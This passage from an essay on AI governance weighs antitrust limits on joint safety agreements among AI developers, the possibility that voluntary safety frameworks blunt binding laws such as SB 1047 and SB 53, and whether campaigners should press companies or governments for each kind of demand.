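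Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's plan "individually", each committing to the same limits. Separate commitments would be easier to defend than a joint agreement, though a court might not see much difference if the companies had discussed the limits beforehand.

An antitrust exemption would remove the problem, but the companies may not get one. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration accuses the companies of trying to protect their lead. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) also oppose an exemption but suggest how to structure safety talks without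 one.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for all joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law is enough or regulators should give clearer guidance. Shared testing methods are probably much safer legally than an agreement on how capable the companies' products may become.

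### Whether company promises weaken the case for AI laws

Yew and Judge argue that developers use safety work to steer governments away from binding rules. A company publishes a framework promising certain safeguards if its tests find certain dangers. It then presents itself as the expert on those tests and argues that the science is too young for strict laws. In 2024, for example, Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare this strategy to firefighters burning a strip of land so that a wildfire can't spread across it.

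They don't claim that the tests are useless. Their examples show that companies made this argument, but not that it worked, since the evidence comes from company statements and policy documents, not from surveys of voters or officials. SB 1047 failed, but SB 53 later required developers to have frameworks like the ones some had already published. The voluntary frameworks may therefore have helped to defeat a stricter law and then made a milder one easier to pass.

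In the environmental experiments, learning about voluntary programmes made people less keen on much stricter rules, but a company's adoption of a practice could increase support for making it compulsory. This gives some reason to expect both effects with AI. Researchers could test for them by telling a random half of a group of legislative aides about developers' safety frameworks. If AI is similar, those aides should be more willing than the others to make the frameworks compulsory and less willing to support a pause.

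Promises could also do harm by making politicians suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. President Trump has asked why industry leaders would want regulation that he thinks would bankrupt them. The timber industry's support helped the American ban on illegal wood, but support from AI companies may help an AI law less if politicians assume the companies want to shut out competitors.

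### Matching demands to routes

In one respect, the case for pressing companies first is stronger in AI than in forestry. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and several of their leaders already say they want to slow down, so campaigners don't have to find thousands of suppliers or persuade executives that there is a problem. Companies can also act while Congress does nothing. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 didn't take effect until 2026. A model can go from planning to release in less time than that.

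People who favor pressing governments first can reply that governments are slow only when they don't want to act. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within two days of Amodei's call for such powers, faster than any campaign against a company has worked. A government can also impose rules on companies that ignore protests, order inspections, and require every developer in the country to pause without needing competitors to agree.

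The case for pressuring companies in order to win legislation seems strongest for testing and disclosure. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind. In Lyon and Salant's model, a sawmill that has had to spare old trees would favour shared rules for the same reason. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is also consistent with this argument. But developers will probably prefer laws that cost them little, so campaigners also need allies who can write and defend a stricter bill.

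| Demand | Where to press first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results and keep existing promises | Companies | Cheap, and easy to check |
| Admit outside evaluators | Companies, then legislators | Companies can start now but could later withdraw access |
| Test every model before release | Companies that already do so, to win their support for a law | They gain if rivals bear the same cost |
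| Pause training or limit capabilities | Governments | Expensive to do alone and legally risky to do by agreement |
| Restrict open-weight or foreign models | Governments, including by treaty | Their developers have little to fear from boycotts |

Evidence from the next few years could change some of these answers. If the court dismisses the subscribers' suit because developers are legally allowed to agree on safety limits, an industry-wide pledge will become a more realistic goal. If a campaign gets a developer to accept an expensive demand it had refused, we should raise our estimate of what boycotts and protests can achieve. One such case would be stronger evidence than several in which the company already had its own reasons to act.

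Other results would favour the government route. Evaluators might find that developers were quietly breaking their promises, or a survey might show that voluntary frameworks made legislators much less willing to regulate. The case for governments is also stronger if outsiders are only a few weeks behind the leading developers, because even a pause that every leading American company joins would then achieve little without a treaty. With a gap of a year or more, a shorter company pause would have time to be useful.
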